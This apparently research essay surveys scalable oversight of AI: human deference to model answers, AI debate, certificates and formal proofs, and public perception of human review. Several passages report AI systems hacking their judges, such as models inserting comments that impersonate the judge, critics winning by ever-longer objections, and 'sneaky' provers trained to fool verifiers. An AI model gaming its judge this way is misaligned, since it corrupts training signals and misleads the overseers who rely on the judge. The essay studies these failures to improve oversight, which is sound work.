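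Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model did alone. On a test of factual knowledge, people did best when they exchanged no messages with the model, and the odds of a right answer fell slightly with each additional message, though this may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

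Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right on every topic, and a person knows the answers to 30 questions out of 100. If she answers those and copies the model on the other 70, she gets 30 + 49 = 79 right without assessing any arguments. Once the model is 95% accurate, the same strategy gets her only 1.5 more questions right than the model alone. It gains nothing on questions she can't answer, which are the ones that matter at the final human tier. The strategy doesn't explain all the gains in the 2022 experiment, because people also improved on questions about long stories that they had no time to read.

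In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers each answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. The group with the list was right 73% of the time, and the group without it 74%. After roughly 1,700 hours of research in total, neither group had done better than someone who accepted every answer without checking.

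The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though it moved them further towards its right ones. The researchers see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits existing beliefs. Many participants took a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the AI. One, unable to follow a legal question, "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The guidance was also mediocre. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that on average only 39% of its suggestions would lead a layperson towards the right answer. A current model would probably write better suggestions, but its mistakes would also be harder to find.

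Specialists face a similar problem outside their own field. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of research papers. One scientist made the same comment on three criticisms of one paper, saying they were no expert in the analysis but the critique seemed reasonable.

### Winning the judge over

The way a debater presents its case can sway the verdict, even though having an opponent should protect the judge from this kind of deference. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read an AI debate about a detective mystery and choose between two suspects. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic such as jargon or faulty logic, sometimes to accuse the real culprit and sometimes to accuse an innocent suspect.

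These tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The experiment was too small to show which tactics worked. Only 30% of people correctly identified the side that was using a tactic, and they were less likely than the others to choose that side. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the tactic swayed at least one of six AI judges, so slanted rhetoric might typically have a smaller effect, although a debater trained to win would also keep the tactics that worked.

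People were right only about half the time overall. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because the experiment used only four stories and each kept the same order throughout, so two easier stories could have produced the same result.

AI systems can learn to exploit a judge without being told to. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics and rewarded them when an AI judge accepted their answers. With one judge, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. With a better judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and the share of correct answers stayed at 33%. Even the better judge made simple mistakes, such as accepting a fluent solution from another model that added 5, 8 and 28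 and got 31 instead of 41.

Debate can reduce this problem during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems for a weaker AI judge, with and without a critic that argued against each solution. Without the critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell even as its rewards rose. With the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for answers that were actually right.

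The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, until the researchers limited their length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this without such limits. They tested limits of up to 150 words, but a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error. They used no human judges, so we learn more from their results about how to train debaters than about whether a reviewer could follow the debaters' arguments.

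### A critic whose claims the judge can check

A critic doesn't always help, even when it is honest. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked weaker AI judges whether stronger models had solved programming and logic problems correctly. A critic could agree or disagree with each solution. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, compared with hearing only from the model that wrote the solution.

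In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic's opinion to rely on. For one of these judges, the share of correct verdicts that involved a check fell from 67% to 82% without a critic to between 16% and 31% with one.

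Five pairings can't establish a general rule, but both conditions make sense for people. If the critique is that an electrode was loose, the physician reviewing the bus driver's diagnosis can ask the technician. If the critique is that a spike has the wrong shape for epilepsy, and she can't read brain recordings, she can only decide whether to believe it. Even if the critique is right, she is no better able to judge the diagnosis than before.

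Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. If people respond similarly, a reviewer could read the AI's answer and one independent objection to it, which would take much less time than a full debate.

### Ruling out a wrong answer

An expert who can't find the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what illness a patient has but be sure that it isn't a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such partial judgments to estimate how accurate an AI is when nobody knows the right answers.

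Suppose every case has *K* possible answers and an expert rules out one wrong answer in each, with every wrong answer equally likely to be the one ruled out. If *m* is the share of cases in which the AI chose the answer that the expert ruled out, then

estimated accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × *m*

With four possible diagnoses, an expert will catch only one in three of the AI's mistakes this way. If the AI chose the excluded diagnosis in 5% of cases, its error rate is therefore about 15%. At that rate, a hospital would need about 3.4 times as many cases to estimate the AI's accuracy as precisely as it could with full diagnoses. With ten possible diagnoses, it would need about ten times as many.

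This lets specialists audit a system whose work none of them could judge alone, if each is reliable in their own field. It is less useful to a reviewer with a single case. If the cardiologist rules out the diagnosis the AI proposed, the reviewer has a good reason to override it. Ruling out some other diagnosis makes the AI's answer more likely, but it may still be wrong.

### As the AI pulls ahead

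A method that works today may fail once the AI is much more capable than its judge. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, models oversight as a game and gives both players Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In the standard Elo formula, a player rated *d* points below an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the AI would win half the time, one rated 200 points lower would win 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower would win 9% of the time.

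Engels fitted such ratings to AI systems playing four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a game involving hidden flaws in code, and a war game. A player's rating rises with its general ability only within a middle range. Below that range the player can't do the task at all, and above it more ability no longer helps. Elasky and colleagues report that, at a given gap in ability, oversight succeeded more often in debate than in the other three games, but success fell in all four as the AI became stronger.

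Engels also studies chains in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The capability gap at each step is small, but oversight has to succeed at every step. If five steps each work 90% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works 59% of the time.

The judge's skill may matter more than the gap between judge and model. In Wang's experiments, the judge's skill was more closely related than the gap was to how thoroughly a model fooled its judge, but 12 combinations of models were too few to separate the two explanations. If the gap matters most, reviewers will become less useful with each new model, however well they are trained, but if skill does, better training might keep them useful for longer.

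### Testing debate on cases the AI finds hard

In the experiments by Carro, Rahman and Liu and their colleagues, the AI side had good access to the truth. Rahman's debaters had scientific sources, Liu's team prepared the arguments with access to the mystery's solution, and Carro's questions concerned facts that even weaker models could mostly supply. These experiments show that debate can sometimes bring laypeople closer to an answer when AI systems already have it or can look it up. But at the final human tier, even the strongest model is uncertain, so the critic may be no more likely than the reviewer to have the right answer.

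A smaller experiment by Recchia and colleagues comes closer to that situation, because the AI made more mistakes. They gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-3.5 got right 75% of the time. People who could chat with the model were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. The arguments may have helped, but people still did no better than the model alone.

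The licensing authority's proposed trial, which uses 400 brain recordings that the strongest model was least sure about, could test debate properly if it added two groups of physicians. One group would read a debate about each recording, and the other would read the AI's diagnosis with a single independent objection. The authority should compare their accuracy with that of the AI alone and of physicians who see only the AI's diagnosis and its reasons. Showing that debate works better than a consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time wouldn't be enough. The debaters should also have been trained to win, since models without that training may do less to exploit a physician's weaknesses.

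Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Carro's main debate result is based on 92 decisions, but this trial would need about 740 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 67%. At least two physicians would therefore have to judge each recording.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) selects hard questions differently, keeping only expert-level questions on which two strong models independently disagree. It then compares debate with a procedure in which the two models work together to find the truth. Any such test needs reliable answers to score the judges against, and Jain and colleagues expect such answers to become harder to collect from experts as AI improves. The authority already knows the outcomes for its old recordings, but a hospital testing advice about a new treatment might have to wait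 ten years to learn whether the advice was right.

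## What people can check when the answer comes with a proof

An experiment on debate needs an answer key, which a reviewer at the final human tier doesn't have. But for some questions, an AI can supply a certificate that makes its answer much easier to check than to find.

The earlier factoring example works this way. Someone looking for the prime factors of 8,051 by trying each prime in turn will fail 22 times before reaching 83. If an AI answers "83 and 97", a person can confirm the answer with one multiplication, without knowing how the AI found the factors or trusting the AI.

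A working attack on a code is a certificate of the same kind. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model worked on it for about 60 hours, and that others can generate fresh keys for the smallest version, HAWK-256, and test the attack on them. A tester who understands none of the mathematics can see whether the program recovers a secret key it was never given. Anthropic estimates that the attack cut the work needed from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. The two larger versions are still impractical to attack, so nobody can run the same test on them, and the claim that they are also weaker rests on analysis.

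A certificate can often prove a claim but not its opposite. For example, one successful attack proves that a system is weak, but a system that survives a thousand attacks may still be weak.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Most mathematical claims take more than one multiplication to check. For these, the certificate can be a proof in a formal language such as Lean, where every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program checks the steps and rejects the proof if any fails, so the proof can be far longer than anyone could read. Guokr's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久?* (2026), a Chinese report on AI in physics, puts the new proof of the Riemann hypothesis at about 17 million lines. A mathematician and Claude produced it in November, and it passed a line-by-line machine check. A person reading one line a second would need more than six months without a break.

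The checker confirms that the formal conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions, but it can't confirm that the conclusion is the one people wanted. Suppose a company wants a program that puts its customers' names in alphabetical order, and writes the requirement as "no name in the output comes before a name that should precede it". A program that deletes every name meets this requirement, because an empty list has no names in the wrong order, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The company forgot to require that the output contain the same names as the input.

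A definition can cause the same trouble. In July 2025, Washburn (2025) told other Lean users, in *Feedback on Axiom + Sorry-Free Yang Mills*, that he had formalised a solution to a famous problem about Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of subatomic particles. His 9,250 lines of code relied on his own framework, called Recognition Science, and had no steps marked "sorry", the word Lean users put where a proof is missing. The final theorem concerns an object with a property named "is_pure_su3_ym". Even if every step is valid, the theorem is about the physicists' theory only if the code defines that property as physicists would, and someone has to read the definition to check that.

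People also have to judge whether a result matters and whether it gives credit to the work it builds on.

### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI announced a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, and in November five theoretical and mathematical physicists had to check it. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), OpenAI gave this result and two others to teams of outside "shepherds". Each team was to understand and verify its proof, explain it readably, trace the earlier work it used and decide how to release the material.

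Guokr reports that the proof runs to 1,147 pages. The committee concentrated on checking which statement it proved. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes checking that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the formal version matched the informal one.

They found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was, as Douglas and colleagues put it, "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. So although a computer had confirmed the theorem, nobody yet had good grounds for saying that it was the one OpenAI had announced. The committee then wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

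The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. A proof checker can't detect this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the idea. For the same reason, First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), which tests AI systems on ten unpublished research problems, had about 30 expert referees give each solution separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution.

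This is the best example so far of people improving the review of a result they couldn't have produced. But it took leading specialists several weeks, and an ordinary reviewer couldn't have replaced them. Although the proof was beyond the committee members, they understood the question, which some of them had spent much of their careers on. Their contribution also had little to do with having the final say, since they could have found the same gap as advisers.

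The committee did have power over the release, and critics objected when it withheld the proof materials during its review. Douglas and colleagues still think a short hold is useful, but they concluded that a group shouldn't set such a policy for itself. On 25 November they released everything else they had and marked each item as unassessed.

### The lattice panel

A theorem can be exactly what its authors announced and still leave people unsure what to do about it. On 30 November, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in high-dimensional grids and is meant to withstand quantum computers. The most prominent is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems, when they are large enough, much faster than anyone had thought possible. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems of this kind, so their users needed to know whether the standards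 were still safe.

The theorem alone doesn't settle that. It describes how the cost of the attack grows with a size *n*, which for a fixed number of components is roughly

*n*^(*c* × log₂ *n*)

for some constant *c*. Both standards use *n* = 256, which makes the cost 2^(64*c*) steps. If *c* were 1, that would be 2⁶⁴ steps, and the standards would be in serious trouble. If *c* were 20, it would be 2¹²⁸⁰, which no computer could ever carry out. Both are consistent with the same growth rate.

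The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 experts according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), worked out what the attack meant in practice. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are still far from feasible. The new attack's advantage also appears as *n* grows, but the standards keep *n* at 256 and add components to reach higher security levels.

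The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much work it would take, so this part of its judgment wasn't purely human. That hardly matters, because the attack would still be hopeless even if the estimate were too high by a factor of a trillion (about 2⁴⁰).

The panel also expected someone to improve the attack in the near future, but couldn't say whether the improvements would threaten the standards. It advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum systems, because quantum computers could break the older ones with far fewer resources. It also advised them to choose the highest security level they could support and to make each scheme quick to replace. This advice depends on how cryptographic attacks tend to develop and how much risk is acceptable. Nobody can formalise either in Lean, so experts could accept the proofs and still reasonably disagree with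 the advice.

### When the answer key is wrong

When people check an AI's answers against their own, the people can be the ones who are wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. They converted the answers to hard-to-guess numbers and compared the AI systems' answers with the experts'.

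Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed at first to have solved nearly 90% of the problems. The researchers showed Astra the experts' solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions and identified them. The experts looked again and found subtle errors in their work. After they corrected these, Astra's score was 49 out of 50.

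If these experts had been reviewers with the final say, and had trusted their own solutions, they would have overridden about half a dozen answers, all but one of which were correct. They were working on problems they had chosen in their own specialties.

The answers that Chandra and colleagues call verifiable don't come with a certificate, so someone can verify them only by comparing them with an existing solution. At the final human tier there is no such solution, and a reviewer given the number 0.0417 would need a day to redo the calculation. *TheoPhysEval* also didn't grade the reasoning. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out that a matching number doesn't show that the argument behind it is valid. With tools, the models in that benchmark made far fewer calculation errors but about as many conceptual ones.

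Astra's criticisms were easier to check than its answers. Once it had identified a faulty step, the expert could rework that step without repeating the whole calculation. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty solutions, now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and he told Kagan-Kans that it has comments on almost all of them. A reviewer without Karch's training might not be able to tell which of those comments are right.

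### Training models to write for weaker readers

Many answers come with a written explanation instead of a formal proof. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried to train a model to write explanations that a weaker reader could check. They first trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for right answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate. Their accuracy fell most on the questions the model couldn't reliably solve, which are the ones an escalation chain would send to a person.

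The researchers then had a large model, the prover, write for a small one, the verifier. In each round:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including those from earlier rounds.
2. The prover writes some solutions in a "helpful" role, which rewards it for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
3. It writes others in a "sneaky" role, which rewards it for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

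A trick that fools the verifier in one round becomes training material for the next. Over several rounds, people judged the helpful solutions more quickly and accurately, even though the prover had been writing for a small model. After training, the prover solved many more problems than before, and its solutions were just as easy to check. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

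The experiments used school mathematics, which people can already do, and the training required known answers. The method also seemed to depend on how much weaker the verifier was than the prover. It worked when the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's training computation, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. Better settings might have fixed that, but the researchers suspected that too weak a verifier may be unable to check anything. People may eventually be that weak relative to the models they check.

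Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose to avoid the tax by dividing the work. One model trains only to get the right answer. A second, the "translator", rewrites the solution in a form that a weaker reader can check, without changing the answer. The new version may not show how the first model really reached its answer, but a reader who only wants to know whether the answer is right doesn't need that, as long as each step is valid. (Debate pursues the same goal interactively, with an opponent who points to the doubtful step.)

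### How many escalated cases could carry a certificate?

Nobody seems to have counted how many questions have answers that people can check. Even in mathematics and physics, researchers have to select for such questions. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) contains 82 unsolved problems, chosen because people could check the decisive claims of a proposed solution fairly clearly. Chandra and colleagues note that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after physicists have built a theory and found the right question to ask about it. Guokr mentions researchers who say they have used Astra to develop a new approach to quantum gravity, which neither an experiment nor a machine can currently verify.

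The share is probably much smaller in medicine, law and government. A judge cannot yet check a forecast that a defendant will miss a court date. The forecaster's record might show that events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, but it cannot show whether this one will. The AI's finding that the bus driver has epilepsy is also hard to check, because no quick test confirms it and a later seizure might not happen for years. Nobody can check a decision about who gets the last intensive-care bed until people have agreed on a rule for making it.

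A proof can't settle what people should do with the result, either. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they were consulting the US government on what to disclose and when. A working attack would prove that a weakness exists, but not whether publishing it would help defenders more than attackers. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objects that mathematicians never asked OpenAI to do the work and that the company ignored the norms of research, which are objections OpenAI couldn't answer with a proof.

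Part of a case may still be checkable. If the law requires the authority to suspend any driver who has had two seizures within a year, a program can check that a suspension follows from the rule and the dates on file, but not that the dates are right or that the episodes were seizures.

Another reason to expect few certificates at the final human tier is that a case doesn't need to go to a person if a program can check its certificate. Suppose a system would escalate 400 cases but can produce machine-checkable certificates for 40 of them. It can settle those 40 automatically and send the reviewer the other 360. Better certificates would shorten her queue but wouldn't make the remaining cases easier.

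People would still have to write and check the specification, and for routine work they could do this once for many cases. When the company corrects its requirement for sorting names, the correction applies to every sorting program it buys. This work takes judgment, though it isn't adjudication, because nobody is choosing between rival answers. A mistake in the specification also does more harm than a wrong ruling on one case, since every program that meets the faulty requirement will pass.

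Software can help find such mistakes. In *TheoPhysEval*, an automated analysis found after the final runs that two of the 50 questions didn't fully specify their conventions, even though experts had written them and the researchers had refined them. An AI could likewise show the company that an empty list meets its requirement for sorting names. The company would then have to decide whether an empty list was acceptable, but it wouldn't need to read the program or the proof to do so.

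## Whether the public accepts decisions more when a person reviews them

Few cases at the final human tier will come with a certificate, so most of the people affected will have to accept or reject decisions they can't check. An organisation might keep a human reviewer simply because people find reviewed decisions fairer. This perceived legitimacy has practical value, although it doesn't show that the organisation is entitled to decide. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) cites research linking perceived fairness to compliance with the law.

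### Ratings of imagined judges

Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments. Each participant reads about an imagined case, and the researchers choose at random whether the text says that a person, an algorithm or both made the decision. The participant then rates how fair the procedure was, often from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). Because the groups differ only in what they read about the decision-maker, that information must explain any difference in their average ratings that is too large to be due to chance. The "human-AI fairness gap" is how much fairer people rate a human decision-maker than an algorithm.

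*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 people judged decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants thought an algorithm was less fair than a human judge. The gap in perceived fairness disappeared when a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the person gave the recommendation minimal scrutiny. ACLE (2025), a law and economics centre in Amsterdam, summarises an earlier version of the research, which compared a thorough review with a brief one and found that the brief review was enough to close the gap completely.

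Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found the same pattern among 264 people, who rated an AI judge less fair than a human judge, and a human-AI pair about as fair as the human. That study is weaker evidence that people see the pair and the human as equally fair. If the researchers divided participants evenly into three groups, they could easily have missed a difference of less than about 0.4 standard deviations.

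Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment gives a better idea of the sizes involved. They asked 1,598 online workers in the United States about predicting where crime will happen, admitting pupils to schools and assigning refugees to towns. Each participant read about one of four procedures in all three settings, and rated both its fairness and the accuracy of the predictions behind it:

| Who decides | Fairness | Accuracy |
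|---|---|---|
| A person who sees the algorithm's assessment and always makes their own | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A person without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A person who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm, with no possibility of override | 4.64 | 4.83 |

The person scored 0.25 points higher than the algorithm, or roughly a sixth of a standard deviation, and even the algorithm scored above the midpoint of 4. A person who usually relied on the algorithm scored 0.20 points higher than the algorithm alone. People did notice how thorough the review was, rating the careful reviewer 0.36 points above the one who mostly followed the algorithm. Chen and colleagues found no such sensitivity in their court cases. But in both studies, a reviewer who did very little scored about as well as a person who did all the work.

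Studies differ on how much a human reviewer improves the perceived fairness of algorithmic decisions. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier research, describes a study in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but still less fair than purely human ones. In a 2023 experiment on lending, adding a human supervisor made no difference to perceived fairness.

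### What people think the reviewer adds

The simplest explanation is that people expect a reviewer to catch mistakes. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia traced the fairness gap mainly to beliefs that human judges decide cases more accurately and consider them more thoroughly. Doubts about whether the judge would hear or understand the person mattered less. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results only partly support this explanation. Their participants preferred the careful reviewer partly because they expected her to be more accurate, but their dislike of the algorithm deciding alone remained about as strong after the researchers controlled for expected accuracy.

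An experiment with job seekers tested the explanation more directly. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), 1,919 Americans looking for work each made eight choices between two hiring systems. The researchers independently varied who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and which safeguards it offered. These are the average effects on the chance that someone chose a system:

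| Change to the system | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions | +28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| A human decides among those the AI lets through | +25.7 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| An independent audit for bias | +6.8 |

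The value applicants placed on human involvement did not consistently rise with the system's error rate. Human involvement added 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 points at 20% and 23.9 points at 30%. The value of re-review after a rejection barely changed either. This is evidence against the idea that applicants wanted a person mainly to correct mistakes, but it doesn't rule it out, because they may have assumed that the stated error rate already reflected any corrections a person would make.

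When the AI screens job applications first, no person sees the ones it rejects, so no one can correct its mistake if it turns down a good candidate. Yet job seekers valued this arrangement almost as much as one in which a human decides every case. Some may not have thought through the difference. Others may care who has authority over hiring, regardless of how many mistakes that person corrects. That would fit arguments for human review that don't depend on accuracy.

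The person's perceived qualities also matter. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, interviewed 21 people and then ran an experiment with 223 on algorithmic policy enforcement. They varied the decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the source of its data. Only the profile affected how able, well-meaning and honest the decision-maker seemed, and it affected perceived fairness through perceived ability and honesty. Human review should therefore increase acceptance less when people know the reviewer isn't competent to judge the case.

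### Giving reasons without a person

A machine can do some of what people want from a reviewer by giving reasons. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany official decisions about a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and admission to a master's course. Each letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. It also gave one of five levels of explanation. In the daycare case, these were:

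- no reason
- a statement that the authority had followed "the applicable regulations"
- the general criteria for allocating places
- the criteria, plus the fact that the chosen centres were full
- the criteria, plus the fact that applying to centres further away could have led to an offer

When decisions came with no reason or only a general one, people rated human decisions at least 0.47 points fairer than automated ones on a seven-point scale. With either type of reason specific to the applicant, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points and was no longer statistically significant in the refugee and university cases. Specific reasons raised the fairness ratings of both kinds of decision, but raised those of automated decisions more. The researchers estimated that an automated decision with an explanation of its cause scored about 0.64 points higher than a human decision with no reason. An agency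 that sends out unexplained decisions might therefore gain more from explaining them than from having a person sign them.

Uninformative reasons can also increase acceptance. Mentioning "applicable regulations" doesn't explain the decision to the applicant, but it raised ratings by about 0.4 points for human decisions and 0.3 for automated ones. Specific reasons may also be harder to give at the final human tier. A parent can understand that three daycare centres are full, but a bus driver whose diagnosis rests on a faint pattern in his brain recording can't do much with a letter describing that pattern.

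### When people would rather have the algorithm

People sometimes favor algorithms over human decision-makers. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study in which students thought an algorithm was fairer and less biased than a human university admissions committee. In another, public employees preferred algorithms for simple tasks and people for complex tasks that are hard to quantify. A third found that people thought algorithms were fairer when the consequences were severe, such as in decisions to bring criminal charges. This result conflicts with the court experiments, so high stakes alone don't predict which decision-maker people will prefer.

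People's expectations of officials seem to matter more. In one experiment, Black Americans preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that few Black people served in the local police. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, human review closed the fairness gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. People who expect human judges to treat them unfairly may be less reassured by having one, although the experiments don't establish that this explains the difference.

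China's COVID-19 Health Code combined an algorithm's estimate of infection risk with officials' discretion, and could send people into quarantine. *Power in the Loop* reports that when people were confident they posed no risk, they were less likely to call a quarantine decision reasonable if officials had taken part than if a big-data model had decided alone. This held even when the analysis accounted for their trust in local and central government. Ethnic minorities, women and people with rural household registration were especially likely to see full automation as more legitimate. Communist Party members were more likely to favour human involvement, perhaps because they expected officials' discretion to benefit them.

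This finding is hard to compare with the court experiments, because participants thought the decision was mistaken and the setting was an authoritarian state. However, officials in democracies can also be prejudiced or open to influence. An authority that adds a reviewer to reassure the public should check whether the people affected by its decisions are reassured, since some groups may not be even if the population is on average.

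### Two conclusions from the same finding

An agency could welcome the court experiments. If a thorough review takes a physician twenty minutes and a brief one takes a minute, the brief review saves 95% of her time, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest the public would think it just as fair. If the AI is more accurate, the agency could let it decide almost everything, add a quick human check, and have decisions that are better and widely accepted.

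One could instead conclude that public acceptance is no evidence of good review, because an agency with a bad algorithm could add the same one-minute check and get the same approval. Chen and colleagues warn of this themselves, calling it "human-washing". In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains why the approval can be misplaced. Patients who hear that a doctor oversees an AI may assume that the doctor can explain its diagnosis, change it and answer for any mistake, when the doctor can do none of these things.

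Letting people adjust an algorithm's predictions can increase acceptance while reducing accuracy. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict American pupils' maths results with help from either an algorithm or another person, and told them that the two sources were equally accurate. When participants had to accept the prediction they received, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, they chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust the predictions with the largest errors. The participants were using the algorithm rather than being subject to its decisions, but an organisation could easily lose accuracy in the same way if it added an override to make staff more willing to use an algorithm.

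Both conclusions follow from the evidence, because a brief review can lead the public to accept a bad system as well as a good one. An agency therefore can't determine from public approval whether its system is good. It needs separate evidence of accuracy, such as a comparison with known outcomes, before it has a good case for using review to help people accept the system.

### Telling people that the reviewer couldn't judge the case

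In the court experiments, participants read that a judge had looked at the case only briefly, so she might have judged it properly with more time. At the last level of human review, more time might not help. No published study seems to have isolated the effect of learning that the reviewer was unable to assess the case.

The study closest to this question is *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025), in which 1,198 people in the United Kingdom read descriptions of how a government handled tax, welfare and bail. A description of AI that mentioned only benefits, such as faster tax refunds, raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, compared with a description of human officials doing the work. Other participants read about the same benefits and then a problem. In one tax version, the remaining specialists "can hardly check or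 correct the decisions of the AI". In another, officials still had to sign every assessment but had become a rubber stamp.

Across the three areas, versions about dependence on AI lowered trust to about 2.7, and versions about decisions that are hard to challenge lowered it to about 2.8. Both scores are well below the score for human officials, although neither fall was statistically significant in welfare alone. People also felt much less in control. This suggests that people who accept AI for its benefits may stop accepting it once they learn that oversight is ineffective.

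But the version with specialists who couldn't check the AI also included many other reasons for alarm, such as layoffs, systematic errors and experts warning of dangerous dependence. The study measured trust in government as a whole, rather than the perceived fairness of one decision. No group read about the same system without any human staff, so the results can't show whether the public accepts decisions more with a reviewer who can't assess cases than with no reviewer.

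A cleaner test would use four versions of a letter telling a driver that he has lost his licence because an AI diagnosed epilepsy:

| | Says nothing about difficulty | Says that no physician could judge the recording |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | A | B |
| A physician reviews and approves | C | D |

Researchers would assign each participant one letter at random and ask how fair the procedure was. Comparing only C with D would be misleading, because people who learn that the case is beyond any physician might also worry more about the AI. The comparison between A and B measures that worry. The reviewer normally adds C − A to the fairness rating, and D − B when people know her limits. If D − B is close to zero, people were relying on a competence she didn't have. If it is about as large as C − A, they value her presence for some other reason.

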